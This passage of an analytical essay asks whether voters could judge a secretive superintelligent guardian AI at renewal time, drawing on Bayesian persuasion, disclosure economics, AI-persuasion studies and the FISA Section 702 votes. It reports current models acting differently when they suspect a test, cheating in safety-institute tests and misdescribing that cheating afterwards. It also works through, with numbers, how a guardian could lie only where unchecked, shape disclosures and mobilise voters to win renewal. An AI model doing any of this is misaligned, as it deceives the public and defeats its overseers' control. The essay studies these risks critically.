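The same sums for voters who started with other opinions are:

| Belief at the founding that the danger is real | After one quiet term | After five quiet terms |
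|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 49.7% | 48.7% |
| 90% | 89.9% | 89.5% |

So a sceptic and a supporter who began 80 points apart would still be about 80 points apart after living through the same hundred years, and neither would be making a mistake. Later votes would mostly repeat the disagreement at the founding, though few of the voters would have been alive at the time.

People had a milder version of this argument about the Y2K bug, a fault in how older computers stored dates. Governments and companies spent enormous sums on repairs before January 2000. When very little went wrong, some people credited the repairs and others concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Sceptics could point to countries that had prepared much less and also had few serious problems. That comparison isn't possible with a guardian that protects the whole world, because no country is left unprotected.

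The quiet years would still be good evidence about something else. Add a third possibility, that the danger is real but the guardian is useless, and suppose that a term would then have a 60 per cent chance of passing quietly by luck. If the voter starts by giving each possibility one chance in three, five quiet terms leave her with these probabilities:

- no danger: 49.3 per cent;
- real danger, effective guardian: 46.9 per cent;
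- real danger, useless guardian: 3.8 per cent.

She can therefore be fairly sure that the guardian works if there is anything for it to do. This is useful to know, but it doesn't tell her whether to renew. People may have needed the guardian for the first two terms and not since, and the century would have been just as quiet.

### Evidence that would make a difference

To judge whether the world is dangerous or safe, voters need evidence that is much more likely in one case than in the other. Near misses might provide it. Suppose that in a world with real dangers there is a 20 per cent chance per term that the public sees the guardian stop an attack at the last moment, and that in a safe world there is a 1 per cent chance per term of a convincing false alarm. One such event would raise a voter's confidence that the dangers are real from 50 per cent to about 95 per cent. Starting from the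 same 50 per cent, one term without a near miss would lower it to about 45 per cent, and five would lower it to about 26 per cent.

But these figures depend on the guardian's methods. The better it is at stopping threats early, the fewer near misses anyone sees, so a very good guardian would again look unnecessary. A dishonest guardian could also let a threat develop a little further in an election year, or invent one. If it could stage near misses as often as real ones would occur, voters would learn nothing from seeing one. A near miss would therefore be most convincing if people, rather than the guardian, had found the attacker, the laboratory and the pathogen.

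The guardian could also register predictions in advance. The chance of guessing 20 yes-or-no questions correctly, with even odds on each, is about one in a million. Goldman points out that harder questions are even better tests, because nobody lands a spaceship on the moon by picking at random from the countless possible series of steps. Voters would have to see every prediction the guardian registered, since it could otherwise register a million different lists and reveal only the one that turned out right.

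Predicting earthquakes or election results would show that the guardian was clever, which few people would doubt by then. Predictions about the findings it withholds would be more useful. For example, in year 5 the guardian could write down how a withheld pathogen would affect unvaccinated animals, and lock the statement so that it can't be changed. In year 25, once a vaccine exists, it could publish the pathogen's description, and scientists could run the experiment in a secure laboratory. If the animals stayed healthy, the guardian couldn't claim to have predicted something milder.

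One way to lock a statement is to publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code computed from the text. If random characters are added to the text first, nobody can recover it from the code, but anyone can later check that a document matches. This works only if finding a second document with the same fingerprint is impractical. A guardian that knew more about cryptography than anyone else might be able to find one and swap it for the original. Printed copies in sealed vaults would avoid that problem, but the vaults would then contain the secret itself.

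Publishing findings that have become safe would help voters even without a prediction. If 38 of 40 released findings turned out to have been dangerous, voters would have evidence that a quiet century cannot give them, because a world without danger would contain no such findings. However, this evidence would only show that the guardian was right to withhold those 38, which no longer need withholding. Voters would still have to infer whether the other 100 findings on the list are as dangerous. Those 100 are not a random sample of the original 140, since nobody has found a way to make them safe. They might be the most dangerous, or they might include claims that the guardian would rather nobody tested.

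### Deferring to a machine

Some philosophers have asked how far people should defer to AI systems that are more accurate than human experts. According to Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, some systems are already epistemic authorities, meaning sources in a much better position than the user to know about some subject. On one view, an authority's verdict should replace the user's own reasons instead of being added to them. Linda Zagzebski has defended this view for human authorities, drawing partly on Joseph Raz's theory of authority. If a source is more reliable than you, mixing in your own opinion will tend to make you wrong more often.

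Lange rejects this for AI. A good record can make a system seem infallible, and users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Its mistakes are also harder to notice than a person's, because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt. He would have people treat an AI's answer as a strong reason to weigh alongside their own. By default they would defer to a recognised authority, but they would withhold or reconsider their deference in four cases:

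- the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

Under the twenty-year guardian, the last three cases would rarely apply, but that should not reassure anyone. No comparable authority could disagree about the withheld findings, because none has seen them. Voters could hardly notice repeated errors in descriptions they cannot check, and they would have few independent reasons to offer. If they followed the rule mechanically, they would defer to the guardian because its secrecy had removed the usual grounds for doubt. The first case prevents this, because nobody outside the guardian has validated its judgements about which secrets are dangerous, except where it later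 published the secrets. Lange's default therefore does not yet apply.

The guardian's public work might narrow that gap. Over 20 years it could cure diseases, forecast epidemics and design vaccines, and scientists could check the results. Lack and colleagues warn that inferring broad competence from success at a narrow task is a "fallacy of composition". The warning would matter less for a system that had succeeded at thousands of different tasks. If the guardian can design a vaccine, it can probably tell whether a virus is dangerous, so it seems reasonable for people who trust its competence in open biology to trust it in secret biology too.

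Trust in the guardian's honesty is much harder to extend from matters people can check to matters they can't. A person who is truthful about small things is usually truthful about large ones, partly out of habit and partly because most people can't reliably predict which lies others will discover. A superintelligence might lack that habit and be very good at predicting which lies would be discovered. If it wanted to stay in power, its best policy would be to lie only where people could not check. A dishonest guardian would then be almost as likely as an honest one to have a spotless record on checkable matters, so the record would again barely change the voter's view. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises the same problem about tests of current models, where a pass is weak evidence about a model if a misaligned one could also have passed.

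### Models that suspect a test

Current AI models are far from being guardians, but they already provide some evidence on whether conduct under observation predicts conduct elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. Developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so people have to monitor them. Tests are less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 said more often than its recent predecessors that it suspected it was in a test, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

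A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. cheema (2026) makes this distinction in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and reports that Anthropic's auditors found awareness of a test connected to an actual choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The auditors used tools that read some of the model's internal states, so they didn't have to rely on what it wrote. cheema complains that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

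In one small experiment, a model cheated less, worryingly, when told it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring the behaviour of AI agents, it cheated in 7 per cent. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 per cent against 53). The experiment took a couple of days and used one rather artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

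OpenAI found the opposite with its own models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), two of its researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar cases from real use. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their output mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones. How the model interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered a good deal. When it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, which gave it reason to ignore the warning, it succeeded 22.8 per cent of the time.

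So tests can make a model look either better or worse than it is. They are still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with higher scores in the test still tended to do better in real use. But voters would have no other guardian to compare theirs with. They would also never see how it handles secrets that nobody else can read, which is a guardian's equivalent of real use. In AISI's tests, two earlier Claude models did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but the institute rightly cautioned that this was not enough to conclude that they never would, partly because they might have known they were being tested.

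Asking the guardian whether it had kept to its mandate might not help much either. AISI also caught five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheating in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of cybersecurity test runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Even when they admitted what they had done, they often presented it as permitted. A guardian that interpreted its authority generously might likewise sincerely report that it had never exceeded that authority.

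All this may improve. Developers could train models to behave the same whether or not they suspect a test, and better tools for reading a model's internal states could show when a model fails to do so. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

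Voters would learn most from checks that the guardian had not expected. Suppose it had misdescribed one withheld finding in ten, believing that nobody would find out, and a surprise advance in medicine then made 30 withheld findings safe to examine. If those 30 were chosen at random, the chance that all would match their descriptions is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If all 30 did match, that would be real evidence that the guardian had been honest even where it had thought it could lie. But a superintelligence would probably foresee most medical advances long before people did, and under the present design it would also choose which 30 findings to release.

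## How control of the evidence shapes the vote

A guardian that chooses which findings to release also chooses much of what voters know when they vote. If it wanted another term, it could use that choice to win renewal without lying. Its goal of preventing catastrophes gives it a reason to want one, but its designers might have made it indifferent to the result. Voters could not check, because a guardian that wanted to stay would have reason to act indifferent. Anyone designing the vote would therefore be sensible to assume that the guardian wants to stay, though this can't be confirmed.

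### A truthful report that doubles the chance of renewal

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether someone can gain by choosing what another person finds out, even if that person is perfectly rational and knows the chooser's motive. In their example, a judge thinks it 30 per cent likely that a defendant is guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction either way. He decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but must by law report the full outcome. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to conviction 30 per cent of the time, while the investigation that best serves the prosecutor raises this to 60 per cent.

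The same numbers apply to a renewal vote. Suppose every voter thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that renewal would serve them, and will vote to renew if that estimate reaches 50 per cent. Imagine 100 possible guardians that look identical from outside, 30 of which deserve renewal. Without a report, voters stay at 30 per cent and let every mandate expire, but they renew the 30 deserving guardians if everything is disclosed.

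Now suppose the guardian designs a report that always comes out favourable if it deserves renewal, and comes out favourable with probability 3/7 if it doesn't. All 30 deserving guardians get a favourable report, and so do 30 of the 70 undeserving ones. Voters who see a favourable report work out their new confidence by Bayes' theorem:

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

That is just enough, so they renew 60 guardians out of 100.

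These voters know how the report works and why the guardian designed it that way, so nobody has fooled them, and renewing is still a reasonable response to a favourable result. Bayes' theorem requires only that their possible later beliefs average out to their starting belief, and a 60 per cent chance of ending at 50 per cent plus a 40 per cent chance of ending at zero does average 30 per cent. The guardian benefits from how the report divides these beliefs. An unfavourable report makes voters certain that they should vote no, but they would have voted no anyway, so the extra certainty loses the guardian no votes. A favourable report gives them just enough confidence to renew.

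Such a report could be a respectable-looking audit of whether the guardian ever closed a laboratory without recording its reasons. A deserving guardian would always pass. Some undeserving ones would pass too, because their faults lie elsewhere, such as in suppressing a safer alternative. If 3 in 7 undeserving guardians would pass, no other audit would serve the guardian better.

The voters gain nothing from the report. If they had ignored it and rejected every guardian, they would have been right 70 times in 100. With the report, they correctly renew the 30 deserving guardians and correctly reject 40 of the 70 undeserving ones, so they are still right 70 times. Full disclosure would have made them right every time.

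A guardian that the public already trusts has the best chance of renewal if it reveals nothing, even when publishing would be safe. Voters who start out 60 per cent confident in it will renew without a report, and any informative report might change their minds.

### Why the guardian must bind itself

The 60 per cent figure depends on what economists call commitment, which means the sender cannot distort or conceal the result once it is known. Without commitment, the guardian could look at the answer first and then write a favourable report in all 100 cases. Voters would expect this, ignore the report and vote no. A rule that forces the guardian to report its results honestly can therefore help a manipulative report persuade voters.

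Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is more realistic than it sounds. American prosecutors must by law disclose important evidence that helps the accused, and major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A sender who already knows everything can still commit to a fixed rule about how much to reveal, as a school does when it decides to report only broad grades. The guardian is most like the school, because it would know its own record before any audit began. But a founding law that fixed the form of the report would bind the guardian only if somebody could notice a breach, which is hard when nobody else has seen the evidence.

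They also prove that no other method of communication would do better for the sender. So even a superintelligence could not achieve more than 60 per cent with information alone, as long as voters start with these beliefs and reason correctly.

### Setting voters against each other

Real voters want different things, which gives the guardian more ways to influence the vote. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who designs a public test of a proposal. Voters see the result and then vote. One of the paper's examples has three voters, and it applies easily to three equal-sized regions living under a guardian.

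Suppose a danger threatens one of three regions, each equally likely, and only the guardian knows which. If the guardian is renewed, every region loses 1 unit of freedom and the threatened region gains 2.1 units of protection. The threatened region comes out 1.1 ahead, and the other two lose 1 each. Without knowing which region is threatened, each expects (1.1 − 1 − 1) ÷ 3 = −0.3, so all three would vote no. If the guardian named the threatened region, the other two would still vote no.

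Instead, it truthfully names one of the two safe regions, chosen at random. Each remaining region now has an even chance of being the one in danger and expects (1.1 − 1) ÷ 2 = +0.05 from renewal. Both vote yes, so renewal passes by two to one whichever region is in danger. Before the announcement, each region can therefore expect to lose 0.3, even though every statement is true and every vote is sensible.

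Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that, under simple majority rule, the politician's test never leaves a majority strictly better off than having no test. If it did, the politician could make the test slightly less informative, keep the same votes and win more often. A majority ends up strictly worse off whenever the politician's best test has to win over different coalitions with different results. This can happen even among people who would all agree if they knew the facts. For example, everyone might want to remove both a useless guardian and a corrupt one but disagree about how much worse corruption is, and the guardian can exploit that disagreement.

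A higher voting threshold makes approval harder, but it can also force the politician to reveal more. When a majority would vote no without further information, a majority of voters is at least as well off under unanimity as under simple majority. If voters also rank the possible situations in the same order, the same is true of any supermajority. If they would also all vote the same way with full information, raising the threshold never leaves any voter worse off.

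In the example of the 100 guardians, suppose voters differ in how confident they need to be. Under simple majority, the guardian has to convince the middle voter, who needs to be 50 per cent confident. Under a two-thirds rule, it has to convince a more cautious voter, who might need to be 75 per cent confident. At most 1 in 7 undeserving guardians can then receive a favourable report, because a larger share would lower that voter's confidence below 75 per cent.

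| Confidence the deciding voter needs | Guardians renewed, out of 100 | Undeserving guardians among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 |

All 30 deserving guardians win in every row. The stricter rule doesn't reduce their wins because they can meet it by publishing a more informative report. This relies on the big assumption that a guardian can publish more without revealing dangerous secrets.

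### When silence may be innocent

The guardian can also persuade by leaving things out, though this often fails in an ordinary market. Suppose anyone selling a used electric car can have its battery rated from 1 to 10 for free. Sellers with a 10 show buyers the certificate. Buyers then assume that a car without one scores 9 at most, so sellers with a 9 show theirs too, and so on down the scale until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing theirs. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both analysed this process. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) concluded that buyers assume anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

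That inference fails if there could be an innocent reason for silence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold forecasts even when releasing them wouldn't hurt their firms. One possibility is that investors aren't sure the manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one.

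The guardian has a better excuse than either of them, because people gave it the job of keeping quiet about dangerous things. Suppose one decisive piece of evidence exists about its term. The evidence favours renewal with probability 0.6, and independently of that, it is too dangerous to publish with probability *q*. A guardian that wants to win publishes the evidence if it is both favourable and safe, and otherwise says that publication would be dangerous. It is therefore silent either because the evidence is favourable but dangerous (probability 0.6*q*) or because the evidence is unfavourable (probability 0.4). The chance that silence hides favourable evidence is:

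0.6*q* ÷ (0.6*q* + 0.4)

If voters again renew at 50 per cent, the results are:

| Chance that the evidence is too dangerous to publish (*q*) | Chance that silence hides favourable evidence | Overall chance of renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 30% |
| 2/3 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 100% |

When *q* is zero, the guardian is in the position of the car seller, and voters can infer a bad record from its silence. At 0.5, voters reject a silent guardian, including the many good ones whose evidence really is dangerous. From two thirds upwards, voters should renew after silence as well as after good news, so the guardian wins whatever its record, because it can hide a bad term behind its legitimate secrets. In a real electorate the change would be more gradual, since people would not all switch at the same point.

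The voters in this example start at 60 per cent, so they would renew if nobody expected any evidence. The guardian only has to keep its silence from alarming them, and whether it alarms them depends on how dangerous they believe the evidence to be. They have to get that belief largely from the guardian, which decides what counts as dangerous. The true figure for the danger might be 0.2 while the public, after two decades of warnings, believes it is 0.9.

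Independence matters less here than it seems to, because the guardian withholds unfavourable evidence whether or not it is dangerous. So *q* affects the result only through the favourable evidence. That evidence is probably dangerous fairly often, since the best argument for keeping a guardian would be the details of some appalling discovery.

Voters could learn a little from the mix of evidence the guardian publishes. If there are 100 pieces of evidence, 60 favourable and 40 unfavourable, and a fifth of each kind is dangerous, a guardian trying to win the vote would withhold all 40 unfavourable pieces and the 12 dangerous favourable ones. It would publish the other 48, all favourable. An honest guardian with 52 dangerous pieces, spread proportionally across both kinds, would also publish 48, but about 19 of them would be unfavourable. So a record with no bad news ought to worry people. But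 a guardian could easily beat this test by admitting a few harmless blunders, and the test could also condemn an excellent guardian that had little bad news to publish.

People may also be less suspicious of silence than the arithmetic assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory games in which players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it otherwise. Many of the players who had to guess the information were not sceptical enough when it was withheld, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. Voters who judge a guardian once every 20 years, and may never learn what it withheld, would get very little feedback.

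### Presidents who release selected secrets

Governments already hold real secrets and can choose which ones to reveal. *Spinning Secrets* (Dudding, 2021) examines "selective declassification", in which a government officially releases selected secret documents to deliberately mislead its audience for a self-serving political purpose. American presidents can do this almost at will. Unlike a leak, the release is lawful and public, so a president can quote the documents and take credit for openness.

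The clearest of the three cases in the article concerns Iraq. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies completed a secret assessment which wrongly concluded, over some dissent, that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Days before Congress voted to authorise war, the Bush administration released a summary that left out all the dissents and exaggerated the conclusions. After a former diplomat attacked the administration's claims in the *New York Times* in 2003, President Bush declassified the assessment's eight pages of key judgements, which helped him answer the criticism. The public did not see the rest until 2004, and then only with heavy deletions.

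Dudding gives two other cases. President Obama released some of the papers captured in the raid on Osama bin Laden, and those papers supported the view that bin Laden had still been an important leader. President Trump ordered parts of a surveillance warrant declassified to discredit the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Dudding argues that a misleading release is worse than none, because people hold on to a false impression that suits their politics even after fuller information comes out.

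These three cases show that officials far less clever than a guardian can use the method. Because they were chosen as illustrations, they can't show how common the practice is or how many votes in Congress the summary changed. They also show how such a release comes to light. Other agencies had written the dissent, a diplomat could contradict the president in a newspaper, and nobody found the weapons after the invasion. No dissenting agency would challenge the guardian's account of a withheld pathogen, and suffering the harm might be the only sure way to learn that the danger was real.

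### Arguments from a machine

Besides controlling the evidence voters see, the guardian could talk to them, and current AI models are already good at changing people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Science*, reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with AI models, across 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. Compared with a control group, the average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points. The paper estimates that the most persuasive combination of methods would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

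Facts worked better than psychological technique. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Models tended to persuade more when they made more checkable claims, but about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive set-ups, compared with 16 per cent on average. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since one model told to make information up became no more convincing. An honesty rule may therefore do little to limit a guardian's influence, because the guardian could choose from 20 years of true facts.

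Human opponents would struggle to answer it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI models against people with strong reasons to do well, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses, but the AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Many returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, and they still lost. They matched the AI only when the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of the speaker's claims that were inaccurate.

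The AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked participants again five to ten months later. Such fading would give voters some protection if a guardian argued its case mid-term, but not if it did so the week before the vote. Nobody knows whether daily conversation over many years would make the effect last.

A guardian might win renewal by raising turnout among its supporters, without changing anyone's mind. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models tried to get British adults, 14,779 in all, to sign real petitions. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on behaviour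 was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Suppose 45 per cent of the public favours renewal and 55 per cent opposes it. If 60 per cent of each group votes, renewal fails. If the guardian raised turnout among its supporters to 75 per cent and its opponents' turnout stayed the same, renewal would pass with 50.6 per cent. In many countries signing a petition is easier than voting, so the effect on turnout could be much smaller.

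Telling people what an AI is trying to do sometimes reduces its influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot. It moved opinion by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent label identifying it as an AI. When participants also saw its instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found a similar reduction, of 48 per cent, among 3,208 Americans. They warned participants only that AI models can have motives of their own and may present information selectively.

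But *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied AI models that argue people out of conspiracy theories, found that telling people about the intent to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. Orchinik and Rand had suggested that warnings might work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes. A renewal campaign would involve both. A warning might make people more resistant to the claim that safety justifies surveillance, but have little effect on whether they believe that 90 biological findings are deadly.

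All these studies paid people to take part in conversations that many would otherwise have ended early or never started. The models were also far weaker than a guardian would be, so the results are probably a poor guide to how much a guardian could change people's opinions. Persuasion also raises a separate problem, even when every fact is correct. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that people's acceptance of a power does not justify it if the power itself produced that acceptance.

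### Rivals, fixed rules and higher thresholds

One defence for voters is to hear from other sources. Journalists, former officials and opposition parties could investigate the guardian's public conduct and publish what it would prefer to leave out, but only if they can find it and it is safe to publish. Suppose critics uncover four fifths of the unfavourable evidence that isn't dangerous. If half of all the unfavourable evidence is dangerous, voters see 40 per cent of the total. If nine tenths is dangerous, they see 8 per cent.

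A second guardian with access to the secrets could do more, but it might not. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure has a downside for the source, each source may reveal less because it expects the others to speak, and the audience can be worse off with more sources. Disclosing a dangerous finding would have such a downside for a guardian.

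It also matters who picks the other source. Alonso and Câmara consider a politician who privately shows the facts to an endorser, who then advises the voters. If the politician can choose any endorser, this works as well as the best-designed test. The ideal endorser is less biased towards the proposal than the politician but more biased than the voters. A guardian could similarly show its findings to a respected scientist known to be independent and more afraid of plagues than most people.

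Rules fixed in advance are a better defence, as long as the guardian doesn't write them. The founders could list what every renewal report must contain, such as all errors above a certain size and all complaints, and require the guardian to publish everything on the list that is safe, whether or not it helps the guardian. Silence would then mean only that the evidence was dangerous, and voters could fall back on their starting belief. In the example with a single piece of evidence, voters would be right 80 per cent of the time instead of 70 when half of such evidence is dangerous, and 64 per cent instead of 60 when nine tenths is. With that many secrets, even an honest guardian would leave voters barely better informed than if they had relied on their starting belief alone.

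The rules would have to work automatically. Alonso and Câmara point out that voters would gain by threatening to reject any proposal that came without full information, but that the threat isn't credible. Once voters have a fairly good report, a majority may prefer to approve, and a minority would find it hard to prove in court that the report was incomplete. A founding law could end the mandate without a vote if the report omitted any item the law required. The guardian could still withhold an item by calling it dangerous, unless somebody else could check that claim.

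A voting threshold is easier to write into law, and a two-thirds rule would make the guardian work harder for renewal. Unanimity does best in some of the models, but it is unworkable for a worldwide electorate because one stubborn voter could end the mandate. Supermajorities help because a deserving guardian can respond by revealing more, but a guardian whose evidence is dangerous can't do that. If nine tenths of favourable evidence is too dangerous to publish, voters who are shown nothing will be 57 per cent confident that the evidence is favourable, and a deciding voter who needs 75 per cent will vote no. Nine in ten guardians with favourable evidence would then lose, along with all those whose evidence was unfavourable. Whether people should accept that depends on how dangerous it would be to let the mandate end.

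## What happened in real votes on renewal

The US Congress faced a similar choice in June 2026, when it let a largely secret surveillance power lapse despite years of warnings that doing so would make terrorist attacks harder to stop. The day before the lapse, Desjardins (2026), a correspondent for PBS News Hour, told viewers that "we don't really know how dangerous it will be".

Nobody has ever voted on a guardian AI, but two kinds of American vote each resemble part of the renewal vote. Congress has to renew Section 702, a surveillance power, every few years, and much of the information that would help it decide is classified. In roughly 20 states, voters vote yes or no on keeping judges in office, and most know almost nothing about the judges because few read the records available to them.

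### Section 702 from 2008 to 2024

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. The agencies don't need a separate court order for each target, and the government estimates they had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works in secret, reviews their procedures and can approve them for up to a year at a time. Messages from Americans in touch with a target also end up in the collection, and the FBI can search it for a particular American without a warrant. Members of both parties have tried for almost two decades to require a warrant for these searches.

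Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 with an automatic repeal date (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, 2025). It renewed the power for five years in 2012 and for about six in January 2018, then extended it by a few months through the annual defence bill. The next renewal passed just after the deadline in April 2024 and was for only two years, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law recounts in *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On*. That year, a proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

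Congress extended a related surveillance power while one use of it was secret, then restricted it after a leak. In 2011 it extended Section 215 of the Patriot Act, while Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, warned that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of it. Two years later Edward Snowden's leaks showed what Wyden had meant, as Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) recounts. The National Security Agency had been using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

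### The ruling of 17 March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved another year of collection under Section 702 but objected to some of the agencies' search filters. Since 2024, the law has required approval, a written justification and a record whenever the FBI searches for an American. The filters let analysts start from a broader search and narrow the results to one person's messages without those steps. The court counted this as a search for that person and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters, according to press reports summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The ruling is classified. The Justice Department reportedly appealed, but nobody has announced an outcome.

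The public evidence was much more flattering. Eight days after the ruling, a government fact sheet put the FBI's compliance on searches for Americans at 98.9 per cent. *Wired* found that none of seven fact sheets issued that month mentioned the court's findings. A staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board put compliance at 98.5 per cent and said searches for Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). The staff did discuss a filter, and said agents now had to record its use as separate searches.

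These percentages cover only what the agencies counted as a search. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that the filters kept some searches out of both the audits and the annual total. Suppose the FBI recorded 7,400 searches, 98.5 per cent of which followed the rules, and agents made another 2,000 rule-breaking searches through a filter. The true compliance rate would be about 78 per cent. The 2,000 is invented, since the public doesn't know the real figure. Similarly, a guardian's published total of 140 withheld findings could be accurate and still leave out whatever it had decided not to call a finding.

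### Who could read it

The Justice Department delivered the ruling to Congress in April, according to *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from Senator Ron Wyden's office. Members could see it only under the rules for classified documents, and not all of them had. In a letter of 13 April, Wyden (2026) said many members were still uninformed about it and other matters. He also left, in a secure room, a classified letter about a secret legal interpretation separate from the ruling. On 3 June, Wyden (2026) told colleagues he had written a classified account of the ruling, and urged them and their cleared staff to read it before voting. The public could not read any of these classified documents.

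Members who had seen the ruling, or spoke as if they had, described it very differently. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, posted on 16 April that he had just read it and Wyden's letter on the legal interpretation, according to The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026). He said the Constitution required him to vote no. Wyden said the court had found serious violations of Americans' constitutional rights. Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused him of "grossly misrepresenting classified material in public", according to the Congressional Record (2026) for 30 April. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a milder description, that the filters "could present deficiencies".

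An outsider, like Goldman's novice, was listening to experts who disagreed and could not quote their evidence. Their earlier positions were little help, because Wyden and Massie had long criticized the power, Cotton had long supported it, and each man's reading of the ruling matched the view he already held. If the ruling changed anyone's mind, that person could not have fully explained why in public.

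### The votes from April to June

The power was due to expire on 20 April. House leaders called members back late on 16 April and offered a five-year renewal with some new limits, but it failed after midnight. They then tried what President Trump wanted, an 18-month renewal without changes, but about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats in blocking it. Shortly after 2 a.m. the House agreed to extend the power to 30 April, and the Senate followed (Los Angeles Times, *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed*).

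On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal with modest changes, such as requiring FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans. Speaker Mike Johnson also added a ban on a digital dollar issued by the central bank, which was unrelated to foreign intelligence, to win over hardliners in his own party, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear*. The vote therefore overstates support for the surveillance power by an unknown amount.

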